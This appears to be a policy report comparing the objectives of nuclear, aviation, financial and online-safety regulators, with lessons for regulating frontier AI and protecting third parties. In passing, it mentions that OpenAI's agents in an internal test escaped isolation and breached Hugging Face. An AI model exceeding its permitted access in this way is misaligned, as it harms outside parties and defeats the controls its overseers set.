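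Other parts of the order may have more effect than the statement of mission. The NRC must decide within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on one to continue operating an existing reactor. Caps on the hourly fees it can recover from applicants enforce both deadlines. The order also directed the NRC to cut staff, though it allowed some functions, including new reactor licensing, to expand. It required the agency to revise all its regulations by November 2026.

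The NRC has been working through the revision:

- On 1 July 2026 it proposed to drop the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", while leaving specific exposure limits unchanged, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026).
- A second proposal on the same day combined 17 changes to the licensing, siting and oversight of reactors, as Power Magazine reported.
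- In the autumn it finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse safety data from military and Energy Department reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that critics feared this would bypass independent review, and that the NRC added a clause stating that safety standards would not change.
- On 3 November it published a rule that sets strict timetables for contested licensing hearings. The NRC had also wanted to limit representation by people who are not lawyers, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*, but it gave up that idea.
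- On 17 November it published a rule narrowing the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had doubted the Lake Erie reactor in 1956. The committee would no longer review applications to renew licences as a matter of course, and would lose its right to propose new rules and receive an answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* gives 1 February 2027 as the starting date, unless significant objections arrive first.

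The work will overrun the deadline. A September timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) puts one of the final rules, on the physical protection of radioactive material, at the end of March 2027.

It is too early to know whether any of this has made reactors less safe, and some of it may only remove waste. Reusing good test data, for example, saves time without exposing anyone to more radiation. The loss of experienced staff is more worrying. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the agency's most senior people were leaving and "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows", according to FedScoop. The statute still requires adequate protection, but the people who judge what is adequate have less experience and less time.

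### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required the FAA's head to "encourage and foster" civil aviation as well as regulate its safety. Few people objected to this dual role until 11 May 1996, when a fire in the cargo hold brought down a ValuJet airliner in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. Accident investigators had urged the FAA for years to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in holds of that type. The agency had declined, saying the cost would outweigh the benefit.

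After the crash, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña assured the public that ValuJet was safe. Five weeks later the airline stopped flying because FAA inspectors had found serious problems. Peña asked Congress to make safety the FAA's primary mission, and an Act passed that October made safety and security the agency's "highest priorities". But the FAA still had to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The legislators who settled the final text said they wanted to address a public perception of conflict and did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions.

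The FAA also continued to delegate much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, who check designs on its behalf while being paid by the company. This old practice has a practical justification, since a modern airliner involves far more engineering decisions than a government office could check. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees did this work, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. On 5 October 2018 President Trump signed an Act encouraging still more delegation.

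Twenty-four days later a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa and killed 157. Both times, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly as the pilots fought to raise it. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not know about the change, and the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing later admitted in a criminal settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.

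A stronger safety objective would not have revealed what Boeing was hiding from officials. It might have made more difference after the Lion Air crash, when the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Safety had been the agency's highest legal priority for more than 22 years when it grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after most other major aviation authorities had done so.

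The reform that followed, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, focused on the certification process. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including changes to systems like MCAS, or face penalties. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and the law protects them from interference by their managers. The Act also limits the FAA's ability to delegate certification of critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

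These changes were better aimed than the 1996 amendment, but the 2020 Act dealt mostly with design, and problems remained in manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. Investigators mainly blamed Boeing, but they also found the FAA's oversight of the company's factories ineffective.

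The wording of a regulator's duties may still matter. Nobody knows how the FAA would have behaved under its old duties, and the United States had no major airliner crash between February 2009 and January 2025. Better aircraft and the sharing of safety data between airlines and the FAA probably explain much of that record. But the 1996 amendment left the same officials relying on the same Boeing employees for information, so it seems unlikely to have changed much by itself. The nuclear reform of 1974 went further by giving promotion to another agency with its own staff and budget.

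Aviation also had customer pressure for safety, which frontier AI lacks. Most victims of a plane crash are passengers, and passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous, so airlines pressed manufacturers for safe planes. That pressure and a safety-first statute did not prevent the second MAX crash. A regulator protecting third parties from AI models should therefore expect to need better information and more inspectors than the FAA had.

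### Why agencies neglect the goal that is harder to measure

An agency with two goals can neglect one of them even if no one in it is corrupt. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, provides the standard explanation. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If the employer rewards the tasks it can measure, the worker puts less effort into the others. For example, a school that pays teachers for test results may get better results but leave its students less curious.

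*Too Many Things to Do* (2009), by Eric Biber, applied a similar argument to government. Congress, ministers and the press take the place of the employer, and an agency earns its budget and reputation from results they can see. Biber argued that an agency will tend to neglect a goal that is hard to measure when it conflicts with one that is easier to measure. A regulator can easily count the licences it issues and the days it takes to issue them, but it can't count the accidents that careful inspection prevented.

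Suppose an agency has 50 staff who inspect existing plants and 50 who process licences. The inspectors reduce the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1% a year. An accident would cost $10 billion. If the director moved all the inspectors to licensing, the agency would issue ten more licences a year, each worth $4 million to the country.

The move would add $40 million a year in benefits and $100 million in expected accident costs, leaving the country $60 million a year worse off. But a director who made it and served for five years would have a 90% chance of leaving with 50 extra licences and no accident. Keeping the inspectors would raise the chance of no accident to 95% but produce no extra licences, so the director who moved them would usually look better to outsiders.

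Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer can weaken the rewards for the measurable task or give the two kinds of task to different people. Congress chose the second option in 1974. Biber warned that dividing an agency does not remove the underlying conflict, because someone higher up still has to settle disputes between the two halves. But the public can see those disputes more easily when they occur between two agencies than when a single director settles them in private.

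Separation is also incomplete as long as the safety regulator issues licences, since licensing produces countable results of its own. The 18-month deadline in the 2025 executive order makes this worse. A missed deadline is visible immediately, but a reactor weakness that the licensing team overlooks may not cause an accident until after the team has retired. An AI regulator that had to approve models within a fixed number of days would be in the same position. It could still have deadlines, but it would need to be able to pause them when a developer's answers were unsatisfactory. The executive order discourages the NRC from doing this except when the applicant is at fault.

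### The case for a dual mandate

Measurement can also make an agency too cautious. If a regulator answers only for safety, people will blame it for an accident, but few will notice if it discourages someone from building a useful reactor. It may then demand precautions that cost more than they are worth. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, claims that the NRC has functioned "almost entirely to prevent or delay" new nuclear capacity since it began work in 1975.

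The executive order gave figures to support this charge. The United States authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed. Of the smaller number that the NRC has authorised since, only two have entered commercial operation. But the NRC also approved reactors that never operated, including two in South Carolina that a pair of utilities abandoned half-built in 2017 because costs had soared. High interest rates, slower growth in demand for electricity and the Three Mile Island accident also discouraged investment after the 1970s. Regulation contributed to the cost, and strict rules can deter companies from applying, so the figures don't disprove the charge, but they cannot show that a change of objective would have led to many more reactors.

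A better argument for including benefits is that third parties can share in them. If a regulator rejects a reactor and an electricity company burns coal instead, people downwind breathe the smoke, whether or not they buy the company's electricity. The Breakthrough Institute's *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society* argued that the ADVANCE Act was meant to advance the benefits of nuclear energy. The institute had earlier suggested that the NRC should consider how not licensing a reactor would harm health and the climate. An AI regulator could face a similar problem if it delayed a model that would have found security flaws in hospital computers before attackers did.

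This argument supports having a regulator consider the protection of people from harm as a benefit, but not giving it the job of increasing developers' sales. A statute could require the regulator to compare the danger to the public from releasing a model with the danger from withholding it, without considering revenue. But developers would describe almost every product as a defence against something, so the regulator would need to hold evidence of the protective benefit to the same standard as evidence of the risk.

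The best-known defence of a full dual mandate comes from international policy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024; published online in 2025) proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would set safety standards for frontier AI and monitor compliance, perhaps eventually by inspecting data centres, but it would also promote research and help countries share in AI's benefits. The proposal copies this combination from the IAEA's founding statute, which requires the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy while ensuring that its help does not serve any military purpose.

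A regulator's promotional work gives countries a reason to accept its rules. A state that will never build a frontier model has little to gain from rules about training one, but it might join in return for access to models, training and computing power. As a further incentive, Belfield would let only countries with certified regulation import advanced chips. He points out that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the IAEA, whose inspection rules were limited at first and grew stricter over time.

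Critics of the comparison argue that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, that software is harder to monitor than uranium, and that the IAEA has failed anyway. Belfield answers that testing can settle some of the disagreement, that training a frontier model still requires enormous quantities of visible equipment and electricity, and that the IAEA is a success by most assessments. His point about equipment and electricity is the strongest for training, but monitoring data centres would not reveal what someone did with a stolen copy of a finished model.

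Spreading a technology can also spread its dangers. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An international agency that provided access to capable AI models would have to judge which models could help new users attack others, and its promotional staff would want to conclude that none could.

The bargain behind the IAEA also depends on voluntary membership, because an international agency can't compel states to join and has to offer them something. A national legislature can require developers in its territory to obey the law without promising to promote their products. If it also wants to encourage AI, it can give that work to a separate body, such as a business department or a research fund, as Congress did with nuclear power in 1974.

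## Financial regulation: consumer protection with growth as a second aim

After the 2008 banking crisis, Parliament abolished Britain's main financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), and gave most of its work to two new bodies. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how about 40,000 firms treat their customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, tries to keep banks and insurers financially sound.

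Congress split the regulation and promotion of American nuclear power between two agencies. Britain moved in the opposite direction in finance in 2023, when Parliament gave both financial regulators the secondary objective of advancing growth. Ministers also plan to strengthen a looser growth duty on regulators in many other industries, which could also apply to a future AI regulator.

### Whom the FCA protects

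Sections 1B to 1E of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* set out the FCA's objectives. Its strategic objective is to ensure that financial markets function well. Its three operational objectives are an appropriate degree of protection for consumers, the integrity of the financial system, and effective competition in consumers' interests. When the FCA makes rules, it must, so far as is reasonably possible, act compatibly with the strategic objective and advance at least one operational objective.

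The word "appropriate" leaves the FCA a good deal of judgement. Section 1C requires it to consider how risky a product is, how experienced the customers are, and the general principle that consumers should take responsibility for their decisions. That principle makes sense for someone choosing between two savings accounts, but a drafter who copied it into an AI statute would need to confine it to users, because a hospital hacked with a model's help has made no decision about the model.

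"Consumers" in this Act covers far more people than a firm's customers. Section 1G includes anyone who uses, has used or may use a regulated financial service. It also includes people whose rights derive from someone else's use of one, such as a child who will receive money from a parent's life insurance, and people whose interests could suffer when someone uses a service on their behalf, such as members of a pension scheme. Its wording may also cover a pedestrian hit by an insured driver, since the pedestrian has a claim against the driver's insurer.

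A similar definition in an AI law might protect a tenant whose council uses a developer's model to manage repairs. It would do little for Hugging Face, whose loss did not come from anyone's use of OpenAI's products. In finance, too, a factory worker who loses her job in a banking crisis is not a consumer of the banks that caused it, unless she uses them.

The integrity objective reaches some of these outsiders. Section 1D defines integrity to include the financial system's stability and its not being used for crime, and section 1B separately requires the FCA to have regard to minimising the use of firms for financial crime. People injured by a drug gang may never have dealt with the bank that launders its money. Financial law therefore treats a bank's customers as people who might need protection but might also endanger others, which is why banks have to check who their customers are. A frontier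 developer's customers might likewise need protection and might also endanger others.

### The PRA's objective

The PRA's general objective is to promote the "safety and soundness" of the firms it authorises, according to the FCA's *statutory objectives*. Alone, those words would seem to put banks first. But section 2B also tells the PRA to pursue the objective primarily by seeking to ensure that firms do not damage the stability of the financial system, and that any firm that fails does as little damage as possible. The Act does not require the PRA to keep every firm alive. (For insurers, the PRA has a further objective of helping to protect policyholders, who are customers.)

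Suppose a bank has made £100 billion of loans, using £95 billion from depositors and other lenders and £5 billion from its shareholders. If £8 billion of the loans go bad, the shareholders lose their £5 billion and somebody else must bear the remaining £3 billion. Depositors at other banks may panic and withdraw their money. Those banks then cut their lending, and a builder who never used the first bank loses the overdraft he used to pay his staff. If the PRA had made the first bank raise £9 billion from shareholders, they could have absorbed the whole loss.

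The objective refers to firms, but its main purpose is to protect people outside them. An AI statute could use the same form, directing the regulator to promote the safe conduct of frontier developers, primarily by seeking to ensure that their activities do not seriously harm third parties. Officials would then have a reason to look at everything a developer does, including internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

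Using the word "soundness" in the statute would be a mistake, however. A bank is most dangerous to outsiders when it is about to fail, so keeping it solvent protects them. But OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face even if OpenAI's finances were healthy. If the statute mentioned a developer's soundness but not its security and testing, developers would argue that an expensive safeguard was making them less sound.

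### How "secondary" works

Better Regulation's *Competitiveness and growth objective* reproduces the 2023 amendment, which adds the objective of facilitating the international competitiveness of the British economy, "including in particular the financial services sector", and its growth in the medium to long term. The regulators must pursue this objective subject to aligning with relevant international standards, so they cannot easily attract business by ignoring an agreement on bank capital. The reference to the medium to long term gives them a reason to resist a lending boom that would later hurt growth.

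Section 1B(4A) requires the FCA to advance growth "as a secondary objective" while acting as its main duties require, and only so far as is reasonably possible. The FCA interprets this ranking the same way in *Our secondary objective*.

An invented choice between three rules on selling investments shows where this leaves room for argument:

| Possible rule | Consumer losses prevented (£ million a year) | Cost to firms (£ million a year) |
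|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 |
| B | 100 | 40 |
| C | 90 | 15 |

The growth objective favours B over A, since consumers get the same protection for £20 million less. C is harder to judge because it exposes consumers to another £10 million of losses but saves firms a further £25 million. If the FCA decides that £90 million of protection is too little, it must reject C. If it decides that £90 million and £100 million are both appropriate, the secondary objective favours C. The growth objective has not overridden consumer protection in that case, but the FCA's staff may well have had growth in mind when they decided how much protection was appropriate.

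The duty applies only to the FCA's "general functions", which are making rules, technical standards and codes, giving general guidance, and deciding general policy. It does not directly cover decisions about individual firms. For example, the FCA must consider growth when it writes its policy on penalties, but not each time it fines a bank.

This limit would be useful for an AI regulator, because growth could influence the rules for all developers without being a reason to let a particular developer release a particular model. But the Act also confines the FCA's duty to advance consumer protection to its general functions. An AI statute should instead apply the protection of third parties to every decision.

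### What the regulators changed

The 2023 Act required each regulator to report to the Treasury after one year and again after two. The reports had to explain how the regulator had embedded the growth objective in its decisions and how its rules advanced it, according to Better Regulation's text of the Act. The Treasury can also send the FCA recommendations about economic policy. *Recommendations by Treasury in connection with general duties* (Better Regulation, 2023) shows that these can concern the growth objective. The FCA must have regard to these recommendations but need not follow them.

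In July 2024 the FCA relaxed its rules for companies listing shares in London. Most listed companies no longer need a shareholder vote before a very large acquisition. The FCA accepted that this allowed more risk and said the economy needed some of it. In January 2025 the PRA postponed new international rules on bank capital until 2027, mainly because it was unclear what the United States would do. Neither decision clearly shows what the growth objective achieved. A government-commissioned review had called for looser listing rules in 2021, before the objective existed.

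The House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee examined the objective in *Growing pains*, published in June 2025. It thought the regulators had made some progress but were still too risk-averse, and it criticised slow approvals and burdensome requests for information. It wanted them to be clearer about how they would weigh growth against risk. Firms told the committee that complying with British rules cost more than complying with foreign ones, but nobody had good figures, and the committee asked for an independent study.

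Ministers want to go further, and the UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* describes plans to halve the burden of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes senior people in financial firms personally accountable for what happens under them. UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026) records that a Bill on financial regulation reached the Commons on 15 September. The briefing notes also say that the financial sector has not grown in real terms since 2010. This does not show that the growth objective failed, because the objective has been in force only since August 2023 and concerns the medium to long term.

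### Is a growth objective worth having?

Kingman and Vadera (2026), in *Taming Leviathan*, argue for more discipline over regulators. Governments face constant pressure to regulate, they say, while the cost falls outside departments' own budgets and spreads across businesses, consumers and public services. Stigler expected a few companies with a lot at stake to bend regulation in their favour, whereas Kingman and Vadera describe a problem in which nobody has enough at stake to object to each new rule. They want the government to measure the total cost of rules, including the substance of the requirements as well as the paperwork.

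Their figures also bear on competition. Per employee, the smallest firms spend around eighteen times as long complying with regulation as medium-sized firms do. A growth objective could give officials a reason to notice when a rule protects an established company from newcomers. (Both authors have chaired large insurers, which would themselves benefit from cheaper regulation.)

Opponents point to the FSA. Under the original 2000 Act it had to have regard to Britain's competitive position, and ministers encouraged it to regulate lightly. Parliament dropped the reference to competitiveness after the financial crisis. Andrew Bailey, who then ran the FCA, said in 2019 that the earlier arrangement had not ended well for anyone, including the FSA. But banks also collapsed in countries whose regulators had different duties, and a duty to have regard to competitiveness seems too weak to have caused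 the crisis alone. The duty may have made it harder for officials to justify strictness while banks were making money.

The FCA already had to consider cost. Section 3B of the Act includes a principle that burdens should be proportionate to benefits, and the FCA had to have regard to growth even before 2023. A regulator that took those provisions seriously would have chosen B over A without a new objective. The amendment therefore probably matters most for choices like the one between B and C, where somebody has to accept less protection.

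In finance, customers often bear the added risk that comes with a growth objective, but they may get cheaper or more varied products in return. In frontier AI, third parties would have to bear that risk, and most would get nothing directly in return. The FCA's growth objective is therefore a poor model for an AI regulator, even though it is secondary to the FCA's main objectives. A principle of proportionality would achieve most of the same savings for firms without giving officials a second aim to report on.

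### The growth duty and the Regulating for Growth Bill

Parliament placed a weaker obligation on other regulators in section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015. They must have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth, and in particular to the importance of acting only when needed, and then proportionately. The duty took effect in 2017, according to the National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026). It covers more than 50 regulators, including the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive. Ministers extended it to Ofgem, Ofwat and the communications regulator Ofcom in 2024. It does not apply to the FCA or PRA because they have their own growth provisions.

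Ministers can add a regulator to the list by an order, which Parliament can approve or reject but not amend. Even if Parliament left growth out of an AI regulator's objective, a minister could use such an order to add a growth duty later. To prevent this, legislators would have to expressly exclude the new regulator from the list.

The Regulating for Growth Bill, which the government announced in May 2026, would strengthen the duty. The UK Government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026) says regulators would have to "actively support economic growth" alongside their core responsibilities. Ministers would gain a power to issue strategic steers defining what growth means for each regulator, and regulators would have to report on what they had done.

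According to the King's Speech notes, the Bill would give leading regulators a mandate to "prioritise growth" without undermining their core functions, and regulators would continue to prioritise their core duties. A regulator can't put both first when they conflict, so the Bill will have to rank them. One obvious way is to make growth a secondary objective, as it is for the FCA. Ministerial steers are more worrying for third parties, because a minister could leave a regulator's safety objective untouched and still influence its decisions by telling it which industries ought to grow.

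The Bill would also create legal sandboxes, in which ministers could relax or suspend existing law so that a company could try a product in the real world, and make the change permanent if the trial succeeded. These are unrelated to the isolated computers OpenAI used. The government's progress report proposes an AI Growth Lab for products that current rules hinder. Another proposed use is delivery robots, which affect third parties because people other than the customer have to share the pavement with them. The government promises to protect pedestrians' safety, especially disabled people's. The general safeguards in the King's Speech notes refer to consumers, workers and human rights, which do not obviously include a business damaged by someone else's trial.

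The government has been slow to introduce the Bill. In September the Chancellor, John Healey, said the sandbox powers would be ready to use in 2027 (HM Treasury, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*, 2026). Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) still described the Bill as "proposed" on 25 November. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the May plans for the Bill came without plans to regulate AI itself.

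Nobody has shown that the existing duty has raised growth. The National Audit Office could not conclude whether regulators' work had made a material impact, because the departments in charge lacked the data. Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026) reports that MPs on the Public Accounts Committee found no robust plan for cutting the cost of regulation. A House of Lords committee complained in May of unclear guidance and competing statutory duties, according to MLex's *UK regulators lack clarity on growth mandate, lawmakers say* (2026).

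Carr (2026), in *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, doubts that strengthening the duty will significantly change regulators' decisions unless other things change too. He thinks the sandboxes have a reasonable chance of helping regulators adapt faster, but expects the Bill to make the system more complex. If he is right about the duty, strengthening it would do little to harm third parties or help growth. However, the ministerial steers could make the duty matter more than he expects.

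### How supervision works

An objective has to reach the people who deal with firms day to day. In finance, much of that work is supervision, in which officials continually oversee a firm, see its internal information and have discretion over what it must change. Suppose the FCA notices that an investment firm is growing suspiciously fast. Its supervisors can take the following steps:

1. They ask for information. Under section 165 of the 2000 Act, they can require the firm to hand over documents and data by a deadline.
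2. If the answers are unclear, they can order a skilled-person review under section 166. An outside expert, such as an accountant, investigates the questions the FCA sets and reports back. The firm pays, whichever of them appoints the expert.
3. If the review finds a serious problem, they can restrict the firm's business. They often ask it to agree first. If it refuses, the FCA can change the firm's permissions or impose requirements, such as a ban on taking new customers. In an urgent case the restriction can start at once, and the firm can challenge it before a tribunal.
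4. The FCA can open a separate enforcement investigation into past misconduct, which may end in a fine.

Supervisors can take the first three steps without proof that the firm has broken a rule. They can act on worries about what will happen next, which is valuable when the harm might be large and sudden. An AI regulator with these powers could have demanded the records of OpenAI's ExploitGym test, appointed its own experts at OpenAI's expense, and barred similar tests until the isolation worked.

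*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that this much discretion is justified only if other kinds of regulation fail, the objective matters more than the risks of discretion, and supervision can achieve that objective.

Other kinds of regulation seem likely to fall short. Detailed rules about testing would quickly go out of date, because developers keep changing how they build models, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe would come too late. Whether the objective matters enough depends on how seriously one takes the dangers, which the Hugging Face breach makes harder to dismiss. It is less certain that supervision would work. Bank supervisors can use accounting standards and decades of data on which loans go bad. AI supervisors would have far fewer standards and much less data, and would compete for the same small group of engineers with developers who pay very well. Their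 discretion would be of little use if they had to accept a developer's account of its own model.

### London Capital & Finance

Financial supervision can also fail when the problem is fairly simple. London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold high-interest "mini-bonds", which were loans from savers to the company. When it collapsed in January 2019, about 11,600 people had £237 million invested in it. The High Court later found it had been a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money.

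The FCA had authorised LCF in 2016, but LCF's sale of its own mini-bonds was not a regulated activity. LCF mentioned its authorisation in its advertising, which reassured savers. FCA staff concentrated on the regulated part of the business, which was tiny.

Section 73 of the *Financial Services Act 2012* requires the FCA to investigate and report to the Treasury when events suggest a significant failure to protect consumers and a serious failure in the regulatory system or its operation might have contributed. The Treasury can also order an investigation under section 77, and did so for LCF in 2019. The FCA appointed a retired judge, Dame Elizabeth Gloster, to carry it out independently.

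Her report, published in December 2020, concluded that the FCA had not supervised LCF in a way that let it fulfil its statutory objectives. A financial adviser had warned the FCA about LCF in 2015, before the company was authorised. Some FCA call handlers later reassured members of the public who rang to ask about it. FCA staff had not learned to look at a firm's business as a whole, or to treat problems in its unregulated part as a sign of problems elsewhere.

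The FCA apologised, but savers could not sue it for negligence because the law protects it from damages claims unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights. The government set up a scheme that repaid many savers 80% of their original investment, up to £68,000 each. The scheme cost more than £100 million, so taxpayers who had no dealings with LCF covered much of the loss.

The FCA's objective already required it to protect consumers, but it overlooked these consumers because its staff focused on which activities they regulated. An AI regulator whose powers began only when a model was released could make the same mistake by examining the chatbot on sale and ignoring a more capable model in internal use.

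A duty to investigate its own failures would help an AI regulator learn from its mistakes, but section 73 could not be copied word for word. Its test for the FCA centres on consumers and the financial system, so an AI version would have to refer to serious harm to third parties. Section 73 also leaves the regulator to judge whether it may have failed badly enough to need investigating, although the Treasury can order an investigation if the regulator does not start one. A department that was also trying to attract AI companies might hesitate to order an embarrassing inquiry, so Parliament could give a select committee the power to require one.

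## Online safety: duties to users and to people who never used the service

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has also regulated the safety of social media and search engines since 2023. These services can harm people who have never used them. For example, strangers can share a fake nude of a woman who has no account. British online safety law gives her some protection, so it is a better guide to protecting third parties from frontier AI than energy or financial law. But Parliament wrote it to deal with posts, images and videos, and a frontier model can also cause harm without publishing anything.

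### Citizens and consumers

Section 3 of the *Communications Act 2003* makes it Ofcom's principal duty to further the interests of "citizens" in relation to communications matters, and the interests of "consumers" in relevant markets, where appropriate by promoting competition. The Act defines citizens as all members of the public in the United Kingdom, which includes foreign visitors but excludes British nationals living abroad.

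The original Bill mentioned only consumers. According to Darlington's *In whose interest does Ofcom regulate?* (2017), the House of Lords forced the government to add citizens late in its passage. The distinction matters because communications affect people who buy nothing. A voter without a television still has an interest in whether broadcasters report an election fairly. The Act also requires Ofcom to apply standards protecting "members of the public and all other persons" from unfair treatment in programmes. Those standards protect a plumber wrongly accused of fraud in a documentary, whether or not he watches television.

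The two parts have equal rank, and when they conflict, Ofcom must resolve the conflict in the way it thinks best. In an important case, such as one likely to have a significant impact on the general public, it must publish what the conflict was, how it decided and why. Its annual report must also summarise how it resolved such conflicts. The published statement shows outsiders whose interests gave way and gives a judge reasons to examine on judicial review, though the requirement doesn't determine whose interests should prevail. An AI statute could copy it with little added burden.

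The 2023 reform added online harm to section 3. Ofcom must now secure "the adequate protection of citizens from harm presented by content on regulated services", through providers' use of suitable systems and processes. It must consider whether safety measures are proportionate to the risk and to the provider's size and capacity. American nuclear law also requires "adequate" protection, but cost plays no part in deciding what is adequate.

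Ofcom generally has to consider whether self-regulation is desirable, but Parliament removed that duty for online safety. Legislators could do the same for frontier AI, where developers have often preferred voluntary commitments.

### Which duties cover non-users

Section 1 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets out its general purpose, which is to make the use of regulated services safer for individuals in the United Kingdom. Most of the work falls to providers, the companies that run the services. Their main duties protect different groups:

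| Duty on the provider | Whom it protects |
|---|---|
| Reduce the risk of illegal content and of crimes committed through the service (sections 9 and 10) | Individuals, with or without an account |
| Keep harmful content away from children (sections 11 and 12) | Children who can access the service |
| Offer tools for filtering content (section 15) | Adult users of certain services, generally the largest |
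| Take reports and complaints (sections 20 and 21) | Users and "affected persons" |

The duties on illegal content give non-users the most protection. Providers must take proportionate measures to manage the risk that someone uses the service to commit a priority offence, a category that includes terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse. They must also manage the risks of harm to "individuals", a word that section 10 does not limit to users.

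Ofcom (2026) says on its website that its job is to "make online services safer for the people who use them". This summary is narrower than the law Ofcom enforces and, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new mission statement, has no legal force.

Section 20 defines an affected person as someone in the United Kingdom who does not use the service and who is one of the following:

- the subject of the content
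- a member of a group with a certain characteristic that the content targets
- a parent of, or another adult responsible for, a child who uses the service or is the subject of the content
- an adult who helps another adult to use the service, where that other adult needs the help and is a user or the subject of the content

Affected persons can report content they consider illegal. They can also complain that a provider is failing in its duties on illegal content, reporting or free expression, or in its duties to protect children, if they are likely to use the service. All these complaints go to the provider.

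The definition leaves out many people whom content can hurt. Suppose a post urges a mob to attack a hostel for asylum seekers, and a rioter injures a police officer outside. An asylum seeker is an affected person because the post targets a group she belongs to, but the officer is one only if the post also targets the police. He can still alert the provider, which must swiftly remove illegal content no matter who points it out, but the Act gives him no right to complain if the provider does nothing. A frontier AI law with a similar definition would exclude most victims of a cyberattack, since an attacker may choose a company only because its software is out of date.

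### A deepfake of a woman with no account

Suppose a man uses an AI tool to turn a female colleague's holiday photograph into a fake nude and posts it on a social network. She has no account there and hears about it from a friend.

The network already had duties towards her before the man posted the image. Sharing an intimate image without consent is a priority offence, so the network had to assess the risk of people doing this on its service and take proportionate steps to prevent it. One possible step is hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with the fingerprints of known images. Mondaq's *Ofcom Keeps Busy With Online Safety Investigations* reports that Ofcom sped up its decision on whether to require hash matching. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes. Hash matching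 would not catch the man's first upload, because nobody had yet recorded the image's fingerprint, but it could catch later copies.

As the subject of the image, the woman is an affected person and can report it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds a deadline to this process. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), written while the measure was before Parliament, explains how it should work:

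1. She declares that the content is an intimate image and that she is its subject. Someone else can make the report on her behalf.
2. She gives the network enough information to find the image, along with her contact details.
3. The network has to remove the image, and any copies that are substantially the same, as soon as reasonably practicable and within 48 hours. A search engine has a matching duty to stop showing it in results.

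The network can refuse if it considers that the content is not an intimate image, or that the report does not come from the subject or someone acting for her. If it refuses wrongly, her next step is to complain to the same network. Ofcom does not decide individual disputes. It can treat her case as evidence that the network's systems are failing, investigate and eventually fine it, but the money would go to the Treasury rather than to her.

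She could also go to the police. According to Ofcom (2026), creating such an image of an adult without consent, or asking someone to create one, became unlawful on 6 February 2026. The 2026 Act also creates an offence of making or supplying tools that generate these images.

If someone's image is posted on a network, the law gives her rights of her own, even if she has no contract with the network. The law's weakness is that she has to enforce those rights through the company that hosted the image.

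### Super-complaints

Section 169 of the 2023 Act allows some organisations to bring a "super-complaint" directly to Ofcom about features of regulated services or providers' conduct. The organisation must represent the interests of users, members of the public or a particular group of them, and must meet further criteria set by ministers. It must argue that the feature or conduct is causing, or presents a material risk of causing, significant harm to users or members of the public, a significant restriction of free expression, or some other significant adverse impact on them.

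If the complaint concerns a single service, Ofcom can accept it only if it considers the matter particularly important or thinks it affects a particularly large number of people. Under the Act, regulations set the steps Ofcom must take in response and the time limits for them.

A charity could use this procedure to show that many women had reported deepfakes to several networks and received no answer. It could include women without accounts, because the provision refers to members of the public. The procedure would also suit frontier AI, because the people a model might harm are scattered and seldom know of one another. An association of hospitals, for example, could collect evidence of attacks that no single hospital would recognise as part of a pattern. But the association would most likely want to complain about one developer's model, and it might struggle to do so under a provision copied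 from section 169.

Outside groups also influence Ofcom informally. Ofcom (2026) says it reviewed evidence on illegal hate and terrorist content from organisations including the Community Security Trust, which protects British Jews, and Tell MAMA, which records anti-Muslim abuse.

### Enforcement

Ofcom regulates over 100,000 companies under the 2023 Act. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of a provider's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

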